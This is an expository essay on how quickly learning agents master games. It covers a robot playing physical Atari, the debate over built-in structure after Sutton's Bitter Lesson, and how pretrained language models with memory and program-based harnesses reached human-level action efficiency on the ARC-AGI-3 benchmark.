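Unlike a simulated game, a real one keeps running while the agent chooses an action. In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), a robot watches the screen through a camera and moves an ordinary joystick with three motors. The game runs at 60 frames per second, and about 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the robot's response, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. That delay is about ten frames, or two and a half steps in the usual simulated version.

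The agent improved at all six games the researchers tried. They ran each game at least four times, without human intervention, and each run lasted five and a half hours, three times the Atari 100k budget. The results do not show how much extra experience the move to hardware required, because the agent used a simpler learning method than BBF and the results are average rewards instead of human-normalised scores.

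Javed and colleagues then took policies trained for six hours on one robot and ran them on a second robot of the same design. Performance fell in all six games, most in those that require precise timing. In Pong, the robot moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where the researchers let the agent continue learning on the new robot, it improved again.

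The robot also has a pre-wired control loop that stops the movement and switches off a motor's force for a millisecond if the motor's current exceeds 1,200 milliamps. Javed and colleagues call this a reflex and recommend similar ones for other learning robots. It protects the machine during weeks of trial and error but gives the agent no hints about how to play.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind Physical Atari, is a founder of modern reinforcement learning and wrote the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claimed that AI researchers had repeated the same pattern over 70 years. They built in what they knew about a problem, which helped at first and was satisfying to them. Progress then stalled, and a more general method that could use more computation overtook theirs.

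Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat programs based on human understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering knowledge rather than what they already know.

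Atari 100k tests something slightly different, because it fixes the amount of experience but lets computation grow. BBF partly supports Sutton's view, because it contains no explicit knowledge of objects or how the games work and improves with a larger network and more updates. But adding computation alone made SR-SPR and BBF worse. The gains depended on researchers working out how networks fail when data is scarce.

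In the same year, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested some of the knowledge that Atari agents did contain. They replaced several hand-chosen settings with parts that adapt during learning:

| Usual setting | What it assumes | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each reward to between −1 and 1 | The size of a reward matters little | Rescale values to suit the game |
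| Fix the discount factor | One time horizon suits every game | Learn the discount factor |
| Repeat each action four times | Players need not react faster | Learn how long to repeat an action |
| Shrink screens, remove colour and combine four at a time | Detail, colour and older screens matter little | Learn from full colour screens with a memory |

Limiting rewards to a maximum of 1 can change the agent's goal. If one object is worth 10 points and another 1,000, both become worth 1, so the agent may collect the easy objects and ignore the valuable ones.

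A small test shows why a fixed discount factor is risky. An agent starts in the middle of a row of nine states, where moving left loses a point and moving right earns small rewards and then a large one. It learned well with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9, and worse with higher or lower ones. An agent that adjusted its own discount factor did about as well as the best fixed setting, even though it started at 0.95, a poor value for this task.

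On Atari, the adaptive agent remained competitive with the hand-designed one, though it did worse in some games. Hessel and colleagues then tested both agents on 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning, and the adaptive agent did much better overall. It also beat a similar agent that other researchers had tuned for those tasks.

These results support Sutton's warning that knowledge suited to one set of problems can be a hindrance on another. They provide little evidence about broad assumptions, such as the existence of objects, because Hessel and colleagues removed only settings that define an agent's goal and its view of the game, and the adaptive agent kept its convolutional layers.

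### Is convolution innate structure?

The psychologist Gary Marcus had already objected to the idea that such systems start from nothing. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that DeepMind's Go programs, which learned without human games, still depended on built-in structure because their designers had supplied the tree search. He also counted convolution as innate. Marcus wanted researchers to add more such structure, including representations of objects, places and causes.

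The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point in *A Better Lesson* (2019), his reply to Sutton. He noted that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise things regardless of their position, so the networks did not have to learn that ability from data.

The same objection applies to SPR's use of image augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each screen, such as copies shifted by a few pixels. This builds in the assumption that a small shift does not change what a screen means. That assumption is reasonable for most Atari games but would be harmful in one where a single pixel mattered.

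Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems still build in a few such assumptions, namely convolution and certain invariances. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how specific built-in structure should be. Convolution and tree search apply to a wide range of problems, a rule that ladders are for climbing applies to few, and assumptions about objects fall somewhere in between.

BBF shows that an agent can reach a human-level average after two hours of play without built-in objects, physics or reflexes. Schwarzer and colleagues compared only convolutional networks, so their results don't show that an agent can do this without any innate structure. More specific assumptions might further reduce the experience needed. They seemed to help AXIOM learn Gold and Hunt much faster than BBF, but those games suited its assumptions, and nobody has shown a comparable gain across the 26 games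 of Atari 100k.

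## Pretrained models on unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

Unlike BBF, which begins every Atari game with random weights, a large language model begins a new game after training on trillions of tokens of text, and usually on images and code too. If prior knowledge explains much of people's speed, such a model should also need few actions, even without built-in reflexes or an object detector. Researchers have been able to test this since March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks and competitions in abstract reasoning.

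### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. In the game ls20, for example, players must work out that they need to carry a symbol across a map and alter it on the way so that it matches a target. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

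*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, explains that the games should require only core knowledge: simple geometry and physics, and the understanding that objects persist and collide and that some pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Human players are therefore in much the same position as Dubey and colleagues' players when the key and the door were plain blocks.

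The designers also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed easier first levels (in ls20, the chance is 1 in 355). At least two members of the public, usually out of about ten, had to finish each game on their first try.

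### How the score works

The benchmark measures action efficiency, the number of actions a player needs to solve a new game on first contact. Thinking, taking notes and running code do not count as actions. If a person completes level l in h_l actions and the agent takes a_l, the agent's score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right\}$$

An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. In official tests the agent has to stop after five times the human number, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum, as does *Memento 3* (2026), a paper on one of the competing agents.)

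Later levels count for more. The score for a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, is

$$E = \min\left\{\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right\}$$

In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. That is more than it would score by finishing the whole game with twice as many actions as the person. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

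### Which human the agents have to match

At the launch in March 2026, the reference for each level was the second-best first-time player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced in April that the median player would replace it, because one person's lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could meet. The same update raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The 20 April version of *ARC-AGI-3* specifies the upper median, so if four people completed a level, the reference is the third best.

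The reference player for each level is chosen only from people who completed it, so on late levels that player is better than the typical participant. For instance, only two of 14 players finished the public game bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. On the other hand, the testers received $5 for every game they finished and nothing for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to stop and plan.

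An agent can score 100% without matching the reference player on every level, although ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as meaning that it did. In a six-level game, an agent that earns 115% on each of the first five levels can use 26% more actions than the reference player on the last one and still score 100%.

### A small network that learned during play

Before the full benchmark existed, ARC Prize ran a competition on three hidden games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, won. The agent used a small convolutional network and simple reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, then favoured those actions. Screen changes are much more frequent than completed levels, so the agent could start learning long before it made any progress in the game.

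That saved it from trying all 4,096 cells repeatedly, but it still had to find by trial and error which ones responded. In the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks without any result before it learned where to click. People finish the first level of that game in fewer than five actions.

StochasticGoose completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. Its score of 12.58% comes from three games and an earlier scoring method, so it is not comparable with language models' 2026 scores. Fluxonian, an entry that combined a language model with a small special-purpose programming language, completed only five levels but used only 11,890 actions, or about 2,400 per level.

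### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Pretraining alone was not enough at first. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that newer models still scored below 1% in May. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives the best verified score at the end of June as 1.5%. Scores then rose very quickly.

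The table shows results on the 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can see and remember. The standard harness lets the model carry notes forward. The provider's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The scores come from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the standard harness since October, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

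| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 99.9% score came from a run of GPT-6 Astra at its "high" reasoning setting. ARC Prize compared action counts for a run at the maximum setting, which scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The benchmark score is capped, so it doesn't reflect a lead this large. Without the cap, using half as many actions as the human would earn 400%.

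Not every recent model can do this. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore be good at inferring a rule from a few given examples but poor at acting to get its own examples.

### Memory between moves

OpenAI investigated the memory problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 40 earlier frames. At each move, it had to interpret the game again without the plans and guesses behind its earlier moves.

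OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, which are easier, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not report how much each setting contributed.

Memory made an even bigger difference to Astra. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned before each move. With the provider's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with no reasoning effort. Better memory does not explain all of Astra's success, though, because Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3% on easier games.

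These features are a form of built-in structure, because engineers decided what the model retains and when it summarises. But they contain no knowledge of games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, accepts them for that reason. The Decoder quotes him as allowing settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer can use.

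### Astra's notes

Astra's notes give some idea of how it used so few actions. It wrote down objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a puzzle with adjustable mechanisms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another game, it recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

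EMPA also plans from a list of objects and a set of rules, but its designers supplied the list and the language for the rules. Astra received only a grid of colours and had to infer which cells formed an object.

When its notes described the rules, Astra could plan a whole sequence of moves before making the first one. ARC Prize's analysts found that models that understand a game's mechanics generally play about as efficiently as people, but a model that misunderstands them may make no progress. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games the models could solve.

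A model's notes are imperfect evidence of how it thinks, and nobody has tested how Astra scores without the shorthand. Agents that write the rules as programs provide stronger evidence, because researchers can examine and test those programs part by part.

### Rules written as programs

Notes in ordinary language lose detail each time an agent condenses them. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an early agent that condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106. Its successor stored rules as short programs and could run them against the record of past moves. If a program predicted that a door would open but the record showed that it stayed shut, the agent could reject the rule without taking another action.

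Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness around this idea. The language model writes a program P that takes the current screen o, the action a, and an internal state z for whatever the screen does not show, and predicts the next screen:

$$(\hat o_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)$$

The harness replays every past move through the program P and reports any wrong prediction so the model can correct P. The model can then use P to search for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal or tests an uncertain rule. While the agent carries out the plan, the harness compares each new screen with P's prediction and cancels the remaining moves at the first mismatch.

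With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% when the same model used Claude Code, a general programming tool that also lets it write code and keep notes. It finished all 183 levels with 57% of the human total of actions. To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues ran a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

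| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No stopping after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The last version did worst because it kept following plans based on mistaken rules. In ls20, it assumed that refuelling stations were reusable, carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Search mattered even when the rules were right. On a later level of ls20, an agent without a search tool took 233 actions, although its program matched every observation, while the complete system took 65.

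All of these methods benefit from the games being deterministic. As *Memento 3* points out, a single observation can then rule out every model of the game that contradicts it, without changing the relative odds of the rest. Suppose an agent thinks a block is probably movable (60%), but might be fixed (20%), fixed until the player collects something (10%), or movable only from the other side (10%). One failed push rules out the first possibility, and the others rise to 50%, 25% and 25%.

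If each action has two equally likely results, an agent needs at least 20 well-chosen actions to identify one rule among a million, but only four to identify one among 16. A pretrained model needs fewer actions if it can eliminate most of the million rules at the start because they do not resemble the way blocks, keys or maps usually work.

### Structure made for the benchmark

Schema's results come from the public games, which are easier than the private ones and available to anyone who designs a harness. ARC Prize found early on that a harness may not carry over to other games. On a variant of the public game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, whose designers had worked on three other games. On bp35 it scored 0% with or without the harness.

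Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text-based games with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of 21 games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 without. The harness thus helps outside ARC-AGI-3 too, though it added fewer wins when the model reasoned longer.

The ARC Prize competition tests entries on hidden games, with limited computing power and no internet access. Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with a network trained during play, took the first milestone prize in June 2026 with The Duck. ARC Prize describes The Duck as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs also won the final competition, with 72.56%.

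Another top entry, presented by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its language model tests ideas with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files. The model's weights are not trained on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is kept in those files or in its current context. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, including reinforcement learning on earlier runs of the agent.

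### Fast adaptation from slow training

A language model can learn a game's rules without changing its weights because its output depends on everything in its context, including the moves it has already made. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent for this kind of learning directly. Where DQN looks for a policy for one task, a meta-learner looks for weights θ that do well on average across many tasks M:

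$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here h_t is the agent's history in the current task, including earlier attempts at it. During training, the weights change slowly and come to encode a strategy for learning. In a new task, the weights stay fixed and only the history changes.

Suppose every task is a building with ten doors, where the same door always hides a reward. An agent that picks doors at random needs ten attempts on average to find it. After training in many buildings, a meta-learner can learn to try each door once until it finds the reward, then keep returning to that door. It finds the reward after 5.5 attempts on average and never misses it again. Botvinick and colleagues describe networks that learned such strategies for choosing between two levers or two objects. The strategy is a prior,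 and it fails in a building where the reward moves after every visit.

DeepMind's AdA ("adaptive agent") applied this method on a large scale in 2023. It acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, where each task has a goal and rules for how objects change when they touch. Some rules are hidden, so the agent may have to discover which two objects combine to make the one it needs. DeepMind trained AdA for billions of steps on tasks drawn from about 10⁴⁰ possibilities, repeatedly choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. AdA used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as its memory across repeated attempts.

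On new tasks, AdA tried combinations, remembered what worked and improved within a few minutes, about as fast as people. Larger networks, longer memories and a richer set of training tasks helped it adapt better. It learned to explore without being given a method, but its test tasks came from the same simulated world as its training tasks, so it had already learned to move and had encountered similar kinds of rules.

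ARC-AGI-3's games are less like anything in a language model's pretraining data. Pretraining may still teach a model a general ability to adapt, because the beginning of a document often helps to predict the rest. For example, if a document gives the rules of an invented game and then describes a match, the model has to use those rules to predict the description. Companies later train their models with reinforcement learning on programming and reasoning tasks, which reward them for forming a hypothesis, testing it and correcting mistakes.

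### What the models had before their first move

Small weight changes and weak inductive bias slowed DQN. Pretrained models avoid both problems in ARC-AGI-3 because they learn within their context and start with a great deal of knowledge. They reached human-level action efficiency without hand-built reflexes, rhythm circuits or object modules. For these games, at least, pretraining can serve the purpose that Zador assigned to inborn wiring.

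The action count leaves out the models' training text, which is far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. Playing the games is also expensive. Astra's run of 55 games with its provider's memory features cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempt.

Some of the earlier training may also have resembled the test. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that companies' models had probably seen a lot of data from the previous ARC benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code without being told it. Developers can also generate many imitation games and train on them. Zeng and colleagues note that models trained on data from before ARC-AGI-3's release scored at most 30% with the official harness. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so a model could not simply memorise solutions. However,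 practice on similar games could still teach it what to expect, such as a new mechanic in each level.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because nobody has run the same network on these games from random weights. StochasticGoose comes closest to a learner without prior knowledge, but it was far smaller and had no way to plan.

The games also leave out much of what makes learning hard for a robot or an animal. The same action in the same state always has the same result, every level has a definite solution, and the game waits while the model thinks. The robot in *Physical Atari* and a newborn colt have to act in real time. ARC Prize accepts that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A language model that plans for a minute before pressing a key can save actions in ls20, but a robot it controlled would need a faster low-level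 controller to catch itself during a fall.
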